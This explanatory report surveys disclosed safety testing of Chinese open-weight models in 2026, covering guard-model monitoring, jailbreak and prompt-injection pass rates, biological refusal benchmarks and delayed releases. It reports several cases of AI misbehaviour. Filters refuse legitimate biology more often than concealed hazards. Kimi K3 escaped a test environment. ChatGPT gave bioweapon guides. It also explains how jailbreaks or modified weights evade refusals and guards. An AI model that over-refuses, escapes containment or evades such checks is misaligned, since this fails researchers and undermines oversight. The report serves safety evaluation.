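The company says this process largely followed the one it used for V3.2, the previous model, so some safety training may have carried over without being mentioned. However, DeepSeek may not have reused R1's safety reward model. R1's safety training relied on a conventional reward model, which produces a single score. For tasks that are hard to check automatically, V4's developers replaced such models with one that judges answers against written criteria. DeepSeek does not say whether any of those criteria concern dangerous requests.

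Lack of space is unlikely to explain the omission of safety tests. DeepSeek describes in detail how human graders compared V4-Pro with a Claude model on 30 Chinese office tasks, and it reports a survey of 85 of its own developers and researchers about using V4-Pro for coding.

DeepSeek may still have tested V4 privately or trained it to refuse biological requests. The R1 safety report shows that the company can do a good deal of safety work and describe it only later. But V4-Pro is more capable than R1, scoring 90.1% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond compared with R1's 71.5%. Safety information would therefore be more useful to outsiders for V4-Pro than for R1, yet DeepSeek has disclosed less of it.

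### How Alibaba's guard model classifies prompts and answers

Alibaba's Qwen team has also released guard models, which label harmful content in conversations instead of answering the user. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes models in three sizes, the smallest with 0.6 billion parameters, that cover 119 languages and dialects. Anyone can download them under the Apache 2.0 licence.

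One version, Generative Qwen3Guard, receives the conversation along with a description of the task, the safety policy and a list of harm categories. It labels the user's latest prompt or the model's answer as safe, controversial or unsafe, and gives the category of harm. When it checks an answer, it also reports whether the answer was a refusal.

The "controversial" label covers content that one service might reasonably allow and another might block. A host can treat such content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). This could be useful in biology, where a university and a public chat service may want different rules for the same question.

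The other version, Stream Qwen3Guard, checks an answer while the chat model is still writing it:

1. The user's prompt goes to the chat model and the guard at the same time.
2. The guard labels the prompt, and the host's software decides whether to stop the conversation.
3. If the conversation continues, the guard checks each new token, a word or piece of a word, as the chat model produces it.
4. The guard flags the answer once it has judged two tokens in a row to be unsafe or controversial. The host's software can then step in.

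Checking an answer early makes the guard less accurate, because it has not seen how the answer ends. The Qwen team found that the streaming version did about two points worse on average than the generative one. In a test of 813 answers, about 86% of the time it first flagged unsafe content in the same sentence that human reviewers had identified. Written reasoning was harder to judge. When the chat model reasoned before answering, the guard caught unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

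### Whether the guard covers biological weapons

Qwen3Guard has nine harm categories: violence, non-violent illegal acts, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, copyright violation and jailbreaks. None names biological weapons. The violence category includes instructions for "the manufacture, acquisition, or use of weapons", so an explicit request for instructions on biological weapons should fall under it.

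Ambiguous questions are harder to classify. A user might ask about a pathogen as a student or researcher would, without mentioning harm. Such a question doesn't clearly belong in any of the nine categories, and the Qwen team's description of its policy gives no guidance on when technical detail about biology becomes dangerous. The guard might still flag the question, because it learned from examples as well as category names, but the policy alone doesn't show whether it would.

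The team trained the generative guard on more than 1.19 million examples, some written by people and others generated by models. It paired harmful requests with harmless ones in similar wording, such as a request to make a bomb and a request to make a cake, so that the guard would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm. The same method could help a guard distinguish biology homework from a dangerous request, but the team illustrates it with explosives and does not say how many examples concerned biology.

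The team used base models such as Qwen2.5-72B-Base, which have not gone through safety training, to get unsafe answers for the training set. The team explains that models with such training "rarely generate unsafe output". A developer's refusal training is therefore of little use if people can download the base model instead.

The largest version of the generative guard scored 90.0 on average for English prompts and 83.9 for English answers. These are F1 scores, which have a maximum of 100 and fall when a guard misses harmful content or flags harmless content. The averages somewhat overstate the performance a host can expect, because the team used the better of strict and loose mode on each benchmark, while a host has to choose a mode without knowing which will suit the next question.

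The team also created its own Chinese test of politically sensitive content, with 1,412 prompts and 4,038 answers. It does not describe a comparable test for biology, and it reports results using the guard's own categories, so any biological examples would be counted within broader groups. A high overall score is therefore weak evidence that the guard would catch biological misuse.

### Why the guard protects only people who run it

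Qwen3Guard is a separate model, so someone can download a Qwen chat model and run it without the guard. *PGuard* (2026), a paper on a rival approach, includes Qwen3Guard among "external guardrails", which use a separate safety model to check the user's query and the answer. A host that installs Qwen3Guard still has to decide what to do with its labels, because the guard does not stop a conversation on its own.

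Qwen3Guard is still useful for a company that wants to offer a Qwen model responsibly. The smallest version should be cheap to run, and the Qwen team reports that it matches or beats some guard models more than ten times its size.

A responsible host may also want a category specifically for biological weapons. *TRACE* (2026), a safety evaluation benchmark, lists Qwen3Guard as not supporting custom risk categories, unlike two other guards it compares, NemotronGuard and GPTSafeGuard. Because Qwen3Guard's weights are public, a host could train it further, but that takes more work and expertise than writing a new rule. A category would be easier to add to DeepSeek's filter because its standards are ordinary written instructions.

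### Using the guard to train a safer model

Developers can also use a guard model to train a chat model. This changes the chat model's weights, so people who download them benefit too. The Qwen team tried this with Qwen3-4B, a small model that was not very robust before the training. On a test with 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, many of them from a collection of jailbreaks, one automated judge had rated 47.5% of its answers safe, and a second judge had rated 64.7% safe. These figures are for the mode in which the model answers without first writing out its reasoning.

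The team first gave the model a reward of 1 when the guard classified both its reasoning and its answer as safe, and 0 otherwise. The safety scores rose to 99.7% and 100%, but mainly because the model's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%, which would leave it of little practical use.

The team then tried a hybrid reward, which took a helpfulness score from another model and capped it at −10 for unsafe answers and −5 for refusals. The model therefore scored highest when it gave a useful answer that the guard classified as safe, and a refusal could still score higher than an unsafe answer. With this reward, the two judges rated 86.5% and 98.1% of the answers as safe, and the refusal rate fell to 5.3%.

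This is a real improvement, and the team published the experiment in enough detail for others to learn from it. However, the gap between the two judges is a reason for caution about either score. The hybrid reward discourages refusals even when the request is harmful, so it relies on the guard to detect dangerous content in helpful-sounding answers. This is a particular problem for biology, because if the guard cannot detect a dangerous biological detail, the training may reward the model for including it.

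The experiment also covered only one small model. It shows what Alibaba could do with its larger open-weight models, but not what it did.

### The flagship that Alibaba did not open

Alibaba's most significant recent safeguard may be its decision in November 2026 not to release the weights of its flagship model, Qwen4-Max. Use of the model remains subject to Alibaba's filters and monitoring, and outsiders cannot alter the weights to remove its refusals.

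Alibaba's reasons for withholding the weights are less clear. The journalists Ding and Anderson connect the decision with Chinese developers' efforts to reduce their models' hacking abilities after the government proposed an export ban on AI tools for cyberattacks. This is their inference, as they do not quote an explanation from Alibaba. The company may also have wanted to protect its technology or earn more from its hosted service. Ding and Anderson do not suggest that a biological test led to the decision, although they quote Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, as saying that models' biological abilities will "soon" be enough to do harm.

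Stan reported that Qwen4-Max received CBRN safety training, which is more specific to biological misuse than anything in the Qwen3Guard categories, but the public cannot download that model. It is unclear from Stan's account whether Qwen4-35B-A3B, the small open-weight model that followed, received the same training.

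## What Moonshot, Z.ai and other developers have disclosed

Moonshot AI tested how its Kimi K2 model handled requests about biological weapons more than a year before Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max. Kimi K2 is an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, released in July 2025. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (Bai, Bao, Charles and colleagues, 2025) lists chemical and biological weapons among the subjects of the safety test.

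Remler wrote in June 2026 that he had found no Chinese technical papers that mentioned testing for biological risks. Moonshot's K2 report does mention such testing, but Moonshot tested only K2's safeguards, so its safety tests did not measure how much the model could help someone who got past its refusals.

### How Moonshot tested Kimi K2

Moonshot's team used Promptfoo, an open-source tool that generates adversarial prompts and analyses the answers. The team sorted the prompts into five categories: harmful content, crime, misinformation, privacy and security. Chemical and biological weapons formed a single subject out of eleven in the crime category, which also included illegal drugs, cybercrime and copyright violations.

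The team combined each subject with several kinds of attack, from plain requests to jailbreaks spread over a conversation. It generated three prompts for each combination, or six if the tool supported both English and Chinese. Human reviewers also checked the results, with one person judging all the cases in each test set for consistency.

Moonshot compared K2 with three other Chinese open-weight models. These are the pass rates for the crime category:

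| Kind of attack | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 100% | 99.6% | 95.5% | 99.2% |
| Encoded request | 97.0% | 89.4% | 84.8% | 98.5% |
| Prompt injection | 75.8% | 91.7% | 69.7% | 98.5% |
| Iterative jailbreak | 57.6% | 21.2% | 25.8% | 53.0% |
| Jailbreak over several turns | 56.1% | 31.8% | 42.4% | 59.1% |

Moonshot gives no separate score for chemical and biological weapons, but the first row shows that K2 passed every plain request in the crime category, so it must have passed the ones about these weapons.

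The jailbreak results are less informative. The rates in the last two rows match whole numbers out of 66, the total for eleven subjects with six prompts each. K2 therefore failed 28 of 66 prompts under the iterative jailbreak and 29 under the multi-turn one. Those failures could include all six prompts about chemical and biological weapons or none of them. Even a separate score for those six would have meant little, because there were so few and some presumably concerned chemical weapons.

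A model can also pass without refusing. Bai and colleagues warn that a prompt may lose its original meaning after several rounds of rewriting, and the model's answer is then harmless because the question no longer makes sense. This may explain why some elaborate attacks did no better than plain requests.

K2 resisted both kinds of jailbreak much better than DeepSeek's models and about as well as Qwen3. It did worse than Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 against prompt injection. Because Moonshot left American models out of the safety test, readers cannot tell whether a pass rate of 56% was unusually poor for the time.

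### What Moonshot disclosed about later Kimi models

Moonshot doesn't seem to have built on this test in its next major release. Outside researchers who evaluated Kimi K2.5 said it came without a safety evaluation.

The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, released in July 2026, has no section on safety either. It consists mostly of scores for coding, office work and understanding images. It mentions refusals only in a footnote about one of Moonshot's own coding tests, which includes some cybersecurity tasks. Out of 80 tasks, Claude Fable 5 refused one and triggered a fallback on 13, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10. Moonshot gives no such count for K3. It seems to have included the figures because refusals can lower a competitor's score, not as information about safety.

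The card links to a fuller technical report, so the card alone does not show how much safety work Moonshot did on K3. But many people who download a model will read only the card. Even a short summary of the safety tests in the card would help a company that wants to host K3 decide which filters to add.

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested K3 on hacking before Moonshot released its weights. CAISI reports that K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop working attacks on software flaws.

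TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the testers ran only some of their evaluations because of how K3 was hosted. Ding and Anderson report that K3 also broke out of one of the UK institute's test environments, although it did not try to attack other companies' websites. These independent findings are useful, but they have little bearing on whether K3 could help a novice in a laboratory.

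In October, Moonshot disclosed much more about its precautions for Kimi K3.1 Pro, though these again concerned hacking. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company found that cybersecurity material had become mixed into the model's training data and the simulated tasks used for reinforcement learning. It removed this material from both while trying to preserve the model's general coding skills.

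Moonshot then compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without these precautions. The unrestricted version scored 90.5% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, so the precautions doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Nobody has independently verified the results.

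This comparison is more useful than a statement that the company filtered its data, because it shows how much difference the filtering made. Only Moonshot could have run it, since outsiders do not have the unrestricted version. A similar experiment in biology would help show whether filtering can remove dangerous knowledge without ruining a model for ordinary science. News reports of the K3.1 Pro launch mention neither such an experiment nor any removal of biological data.

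Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This threshold rises whenever another company releases a more capable model, so it would allow Moonshot to publish a model that could do serious damage if a stronger one already existed.

### What Z.ai reported about GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the American testing body CAISI called it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. According to CAISI, Z.ai published coding results but "did not self-report results for safeguards benchmarks". Z.ai also reported no results for hacking ability or for agent security, a model's resistance to being hijacked while it uses tools on someone's behalf.

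CAISI's remark covers only what Z.ai published, and the company may have done more in private. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests. It also found that the model answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, though much more often than American ones. Z.ai probably trained the model to refuse at least some requests, and it could have told users how it did this and how well it worked.

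### Why Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back its weights because the model had become better at hacking than the company expected. Z.ai had trained it to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The company was surprised by how much the model also improved at turning those flaws into working attacks.

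Z.ai's own results show a larger gain in exploiting known flaws than in finding them. From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, the score rose from 77.2% to 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find the flaws, and from 24.4% to 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether it can exploit them. On ExploitGym, another exploitation test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks within a six-hour limit, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2.

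These figures come from Z.ai, but at least one has independent support. The American and British testers scored GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench, almost the same as Z.ai's figure. GLM-5.3 was still well behind the best American models on this test, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 76.5% according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The model whose weights Z.ai delayed was therefore not the most dangerous of its kind, although the stronger models were closed.

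Z.ai said it would spend about two weeks testing the model and strengthening its safety controls. It set up a tiered access programme that let selected security partners, which Axios does not name, use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. The company delayed only the release of the weights. Customers could already use the hosted model through Z.ai's coding products and its API, which lets other software connect to the model.

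Z.ai had also worked with security teams in China to look for flaws in real open-source software. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that they found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, including 1,097 of medium to high severity. Z.ai published a ledger to track them but had publicly disclosed only 53 at launch, keeping most of the rest secret while it notified the affected projects.

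This is a good reason for a delay. If a project's maintainers repair a flaw before the weights become public, an attacker who downloads the model has one less target. Two weeks is a short time to repair thousands of flaws, but even partial repairs would reduce the danger.

While the main model's weights were still delayed, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters, under the permissive MIT licence. Flash may have been much worse at hacking, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives no cybersecurity scores for it.

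The wait also did not satisfy everyone. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws, and this requirement has no end date.

### What Z.ai published after the delay

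Z.ai put the weights of GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face on 28 August, two weeks after the launch. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, found the model card unusually frank about hacking. Z.ai says there, under the heading "Emergent Cyber Capability", that the model's abilities developed faster than expected, with the largest gains in the later stages of an attack.

The card is a clear improvement on what Z.ai had reported for GLM-5.2. It gives several hacking scores for GLM-5.3 and, for comparison, GLM-5.2. Z.ai first published the GLM-5.2 scores when it launched GLM-5.3, almost two months after releasing the older model.

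The effect of the two weeks of strengthening is less clear. The CyberGym and ExploitBench scores in the model card are the same as those Z.ai reported at launch. The company may not have repeated the tests, or it may have trained the model to refuse more requests without reducing its underlying ability, which would protect a hosted service better than downloaded weights. Z.ai acknowledged at launch that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

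Accounts of the release, such as IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI*, do not mention any published findings from the security partners or any level of hacking ability at which Z.ai would have kept the weights private permanently.

Z.ai went further with GLM-5.4 in November, withholding the weights without setting a release date, so the delay of GLM-5.3 was not a one-off. That earlier delay would be a better example for biosecurity if Z.ai had published what its partners tested and what result would have stopped the release.

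### Tencent's biological test of Hy4

Tencent has come closest to reporting the kind of biological test missing from the other companies' disclosures. When it launched Hy4 on 4 November 2026, it said its testing had found that the model could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier, according to a Reuters report by Sunil and Baptista. If this is correct, removing the model's refusals would not by itself make Hy4 very useful to an attacker.

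Tencent also said that Hy4 knew a great deal about biology but was worse than some of the most advanced models at designing open-ended experiments, according to UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with cyber misuse safeguards*. This is a plausible but incomplete reason for its conclusion. A novice may not need help designing a new experiment. He could benefit more from help understanding a known procedure or working out why it failed, and a model may be good at providing this without being good at original research.

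The launch coverage does not explain how Tencent tested Hy4's biological ability. It includes no score, comparison with human experts or definition of "meaningfully", and leaves unclear whether the model refused any of the questions. These details belong in Hy4's promised safety report.

Tencent removed material on attacking computer systems from the training data, but the launch coverage describes no similar removal for biology. Leaving biology in may be reasonable if the model really was too weak to help with harmful experiments, because filtering it out could make the model worse at legitimate science. But Tencent would have to repeat the test for each new model, because a stronger one might get a different result.

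Even so, Hy4's launch was a change from Tencent's August preview. The contents list of the preview's model card has headings for known limitations, deployment and further training, but not for safety.

### MiniMax and Xiaomi

MiniMax and Xiaomi have been much less prominent in discussions of safety, and neither appears in Ding and Anderson's account of the Chinese developers that reduced their models' hacking abilities or took other security precautions before a release. This is weak evidence about what the two companies do in private, and a news article about hacking might easily leave out a biological test.

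Disclosure is more urgent for Xiaomi, whose MiMo-V2.6 weights are already public, than for MiniMax, which may not have released the weights of its October update.

### Why precautions against hacking came first

Chinese developers' most visible precautions in 2026 concerned hacking. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, while Moonshot and Tencent removed hacking material from their models' training data. The developers usually treated biology as a problem for the near future. In November, Yao Shunyu of Tencent used the word "soon" about biological ability, although China's AI regulator had warned about AI and biology two months earlier.

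Moonshot included biological weapons in its test of K2 in 2025, Tencent tested Hy4's biological ability, and Alibaba reportedly gave Qwen4-Max safety training for CBRN risks. But none of the three has said that it delayed a release, withheld weights or removed training data because of a biological risk.

Ding and Anderson link the precautions to China's proposed export ban on AI tools for cyberattacks. The proposal may have influenced the November releases, but it does not explain the earlier ones well. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the proposal. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro only about a week after it, and must have removed the training data well before then. The companies may have known what the government was planning, but they also had other reasons to act.

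One is that people were already using AI models in cyberattacks. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. In August, researchers at Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. A developer that ignored such reports would risk its reputation and perhaps its customers. Biology has no comparable record of attacks, so developers can more easily postpone precautions, but the first serious case could do far more harm than a typical hack.

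Hacking is also easier to test. A computer can check whether a model has triggered a software error, so a company can run hundreds of tasks and compare successive versions of a model. Biological tests are harder to automate because they often need experts or laboratory work. Z.ai noticed an unexpected jump in hacking ability because it had benchmarks for it. A company without similar tests in biology could miss an equally large jump in biological ability.

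The precautions may not transfer well to biology either. A two-week delay gives developers time to fix some vulnerable software but would do little to prepare vaccines or hospitals. In biology, a delay would mainly help by giving the AI developer a chance to discover a problem and decide not to release the weights.

Filtering is more promising because it changes what the model knows. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing material on cyberattacks was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", though not perfect. Moonshot's results support both points, since filtering reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking score but left it better at hacking than its predecessor. If filtering worked equally well in biology, a filtered new model could still be more dangerous than an old unfiltered one.

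### The developers compared

The table covers what the companies have disclosed and what others have reported about them as of early December 2026. A company with a "None known" entry may still have tested a model without telling anyone.

| Developer | Biological capability test | Biological refusal test | Training method described | Outside testing before release | Release held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
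| DeepSeek | None known | No separate biology score in R1's safety tests | Safety reward model for R1; no refusal training described for V4 | None known | None known |
| Alibaba | None known | No separate biology score in Qwen3Guard's tests | Guard model used to train a small Qwen model; CBRN safety training reported for Qwen4-Max | None known | Yes: Qwen4-Max weights withheld, reason unclear |
| Moonshot AI | None known | Yes for K2, but combined with chemical weapons and pooled with other crimes | Hacking data removed for K3.1 Pro | Yes for K3, by British and American government testers, on hacking | None known |
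| Z.ai | None known | No results reported for GLM-5.2 | Safety strengthening for GLM-5.3, without a detailed method | Yes for GLM-5.3, by selected security partners | Yes: GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of hacking; GLM-5.4 with no date set |
| Tencent | Yes for Hy4, with a conclusion but no published score known | None known | Hacking data removed for Hy4 | None known | Weights came 16 days after the hosted model; no biological reason known |
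| MiniMax | None known | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| Xiaomi | None known | None known | None known | None known | None known |

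## What outside testers found when they put biological questions to Chinese models

In February 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that a DeepSeek model had done "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" in Anthropic's national security evaluations. He said this was because it had no blocks at all against generating information about biological weapons that is hard to find elsewhere. Since then, outside testers have measured how often several Chinese models answer sensitive biological questions, how much detail they give and, in one study, whether specialist software rates their answers as biologically plausible.

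Amodei did not think the models of early 2025 were "literally dangerous in this way", although he thought they might become so that year or the next. He gave no scores, so others could not check his early warning, and Anthropic competes with DeepSeek. A witness gave the U.S. Congress (2025) a similar account in written answers after a hearing that June. The witness's organisation had tested DeepSeek's R1 and found that it "rarely refused to answer questions relevant to dangerous national security issues" compared with American models. It also found that R1 lagged behind American models in scientific understanding, which may have limited how much dangerous information its answers contained.

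### What CAISI tested before July 2026

CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. When testers used public jailbreaks, the models gave detailed answers to harmful requests 95% to 100% of the time, compared with 5% to 12% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. These results broadly match DeepSeek's own tests of R1 without its filter. TechRepublic's examples of harmful requests are phishing and malware, so the figures don't establish that the models would answer harmful biological questions as readily, though they probably would.

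In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. It also measured, in four languages, how often the model's answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. It published no results on whether the model would refuse dangerous requests in biology or any other field.

Some of CAISI's capability tests include biology. For example, its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro uses CAISI's version of FrontierScience, a set of difficult problems in physics, chemistry and biology. These problems measure scientific ability and don't test whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

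### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on biology

CAISI's most informative test of biological safeguards is in its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, completed on 8 July 2026, about three weeks after the model's release. CAISI wrote its own set of sensitive biological questions and kept them private. This stops developers from training their models to do well on them and avoids giving the public a list of sensitive topics, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how dangerous the questions were or how many of them an ordinary biologist might ask.

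CAISI measured compliance and detail. Compliance was the share of answers that other AI models judged "fully compliant" with the request. To measure detail, CAISI used a list of keywords that a relevant answer to each question would contain and calculated the percentage that appeared in the model's answer.

CAISI's biology test scored an answer's detail by the share of listed terms it used, and did not measure accuracy. If the question were how to bake bread and the list had ten terms, such as "yeast", "knead" and "oven", an answer that used eight of them would score 80% even if it gave the wrong oven temperature. A high score therefore shows that a model was willing to discuss the subject at length, but not that its advice would work.

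GLM-5.2 answered the sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, but much more often than the American models. Its answers also contained more relevant detail than the American models' answers. The American models in CAISI's safeguard tests were versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Publicly available jailbreaks worked less well than the DeepSeek results of 2025 might suggest. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "moderately robust" to them in both biology and hacking, and found that they often made its answers less detailed. Moonshot had similarly found, when it tested Kimi K2, that elaborate rewriting of a question sometimes destroyed its meaning. But an expert who designed new jailbreaks for GLM-5.2 might do better.

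CAISI's hacking results suggest another weakness. GLM-5.2 refused most of the agency's 30 hacking requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, but it never refused when given ten tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks without an openly malicious purpose. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping to develop such attacks when the user doesn't sound malicious.

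The same may be true in biology, where somebody planning an attack has good reason to sound like a student or a scientist. CAISI doesn't specify whether its biological questions stated a harmful purpose, so its results can't show whether it is. The wording of the requests may also partly explain why GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI but declined at least some of CAISI's sensitive questions.

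CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusal training intact. It describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because users can alter open weights to remove refusals.

### Why the American filters complicate the comparison

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on rented servers. It used a compressed version that seems to be the one Z.ai serves to customers, and checked the setup by reproducing some of Z.ai's published scores. It also hosted the other Chinese models itself and added no filters to any of them.

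This test realistically reflects what someone gets by downloading the weights. CAISI warns that results could differ on Z.ai's own service, which may have additional safeguards.

CAISI tested the American models as hosted services with their usual filters on, including any the developer had built for a particular subject, so it compared a Chinese model alone with an American model plus its filters. The comparison is fair for a user choosing between the two, because the American models come only in that form. But it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from better refusal training and how much from the filters.

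A separate study suggests that the filters matter a great deal. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, gave American models a range of biological research tasks and recorded whether each refusal came from the provider's filter or from the model. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the tasks based on legitimate research, while the model itself declined only 4%.

These two figures make it plausible that filters account for much of the American advantage in CAISI's test, though the tasks were different from CAISI's questions. Without a filter, GPT-5.5 might refuse more than 4% of the tasks, because it might have refused some of the requests that the filter blocked.

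For its capability tests, CAISI had access to versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with the filters disabled. Putting the biological questions to those versions would show how the models' own refusals compare with GLM-5.2's, but CAISI does not report having done so. The comparison would help in judging what might happen if an American company published its weights, since the weights would not include the filters.

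### The cost of refusing legitimate biology

A low refusal rate is not always a fault. CAISI's report includes no matching set of harmless biology questions, so it can't show whether the American models were better at recognising dangerous questions or refused more questions of every kind. *BioSecBench-Refusal* was designed to distinguish between these possibilities.

Fourteen subject experts wrote the benchmark's 107 tasks, most of which come with data for the model to analyse. They adapted 61 "Routine" tasks from published research. One resembles work on antivenoms, so it mentions a toxin even though its purpose is medical. The other 46 are "Red-Team" tasks, fictional projects that look like normal research but involve a biological hazard that the wording doesn't reveal. An ideal assistant would accept most of the Routine tasks and refuse the Red-Team ones.

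Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it use files and tools as an agent, running every task three times with each. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the Routine tasks, which were legitimate research, and from 1% to 62% on the Red-Team tasks, which concealed hazards. Nearly every combination refused the Routine tasks more often, which is roughly the opposite of what a safeguard should do.

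The two refusal rates also had a correlation of 0.91, meaning that systems that caught more of the hazards usually did so by refusing more of everything. Wintermute and colleagues think the filters react to alarming words such as "pathogen" without analysing the biology behind them. The excess of refusals on Routine tasks also grew as the work's biosafety level (how much containment a laboratory needs) rose from one to three. Researchers who study dangerous diseases to prevent them may therefore have the most trouble getting help.

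The models sometimes flagged hazards they had otherwise missed when the researchers asked them to judge whether a task was safe instead of asking them to do it. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the Red-Team tasks when asked to judge them, compared with 13% when asked to do them. The improvement is small and rests on few cases, because the filters blocked so many tasks before they reached the models.

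The Routine tasks aren't perfectly safe, and Wintermute and colleagues do not claim that a model should accept all of them. Some refusals may reflect a deliberate choice to be stricter than the scientific journals that published the research behind these tasks. A company that serves verified scientists could reasonably accept more tasks than one that serves the public. Even if a model accepts a task, DNA order screening or the difficulty of the laboratory work could still stop an attacker.

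The study tested only American models, so it doesn't show how GLM-5.2 or Kimi K2.6 would perform. They might refuse fewer legitimate tasks but miss more hazards, or they might refuse fewer and still catch about as many hazards. Running the same benchmark on Chinese models would distinguish between these possibilities, and it would be a fairer test than a refusal rate alone.

Deciding how cautious to make a model is also harder for developers who publish weights, because they have to train one level of caution into it for all users. A hosted service can relax its filters for a university laboratory and keep them strict for everyone else. Anyone who dislikes an open-weight model's level of caution can try to change it.

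American companies also face pressure both to block dangerous requests and to avoid refusing legitimate ones. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI executives told staff models shouldn't refuse so often that they blocked health researchers. From the summer of 2025, hundreds of users reportedly asked ChatGPT about making biological weapons or poisons, and some received step-by-step guides that employees thought a high school biology student could follow. OpenAI could at least see the requests and suspend the accounts.

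### Why refusal rates do not measure what a model can produce

Even a perfect count of refusals would not measure the quality of the answers. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*. Most of them work at Peking University, so the paper is also an example of Chinese researchers examining the problem in public.

Their test, SPIKE-Bench, contains 631 prompts that ask a model to design a toxic protein. A protein is a chain of smaller units called amino acids, and a model can write one as a string of letters. To most people, and to most safety filters, a dangerous string looks no different from gibberish. The researchers therefore passed each answer through three stages:

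1. **Compliance.** Did the model try to answer, or did it refuse?
2. **Plausibility.** Does the answer contain a string that resembles a real protein, according to software trained on natural ones?
3. **Toxicity.** Does another program predict that the protein would be toxic?

They call the share of prompts that lead to an answer passing all three stages the Functional Harmfulness Rate:

Functional Harmfulness Rate = answers that pass every stage ÷ all prompts

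Kimi K2, for example, refused only one of the 631 prompts. About 143 of its answers (22.7%) passed every stage. The others failed mainly because the model produced either no usable protein or a protein that the software rated implausible.

The team tested 32 models, of which 11 were Chinese. These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer's country | Prompts refused | Functional Harmfulness Rate |
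|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | United States | 6.7% | 50.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (open weights) | United States | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 42.3% | 24.1% |
| Kimi K2 | China | 0.2% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 0.0% | 21.9% |
| GLM-4.6 | China | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 0.3% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | China | 4.4% | 11.6% |
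| Qwen3-8B | China | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5 | United States | 97.5% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | United States | 100.0% | 0.0% |

The Chinese models rarely refused. GLM-4.6 had the highest refusal rate among them, at 13.3% of the prompts. All five models that refused more than 90% were American, from Anthropic and OpenAI.

But the five models with the highest Functional Harmfulness Rates were also American. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, has open weights, so Chinese companies were not the only ones in this test whose open-weight models would help with such requests. It would be more accurate to divide the models into a small group with strong refusals and a large, international group without them.

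Across all 32 models, refusal rates had almost no correlation with the Functional Harmfulness Rate (−0.05). DeepSeek-V3, which refused no prompts, had nearly the same harmfulness rate as GPT-5.2, which refused more than 40% of them. Qwen3-8B also refused no prompts but could rarely write a plausible protein.

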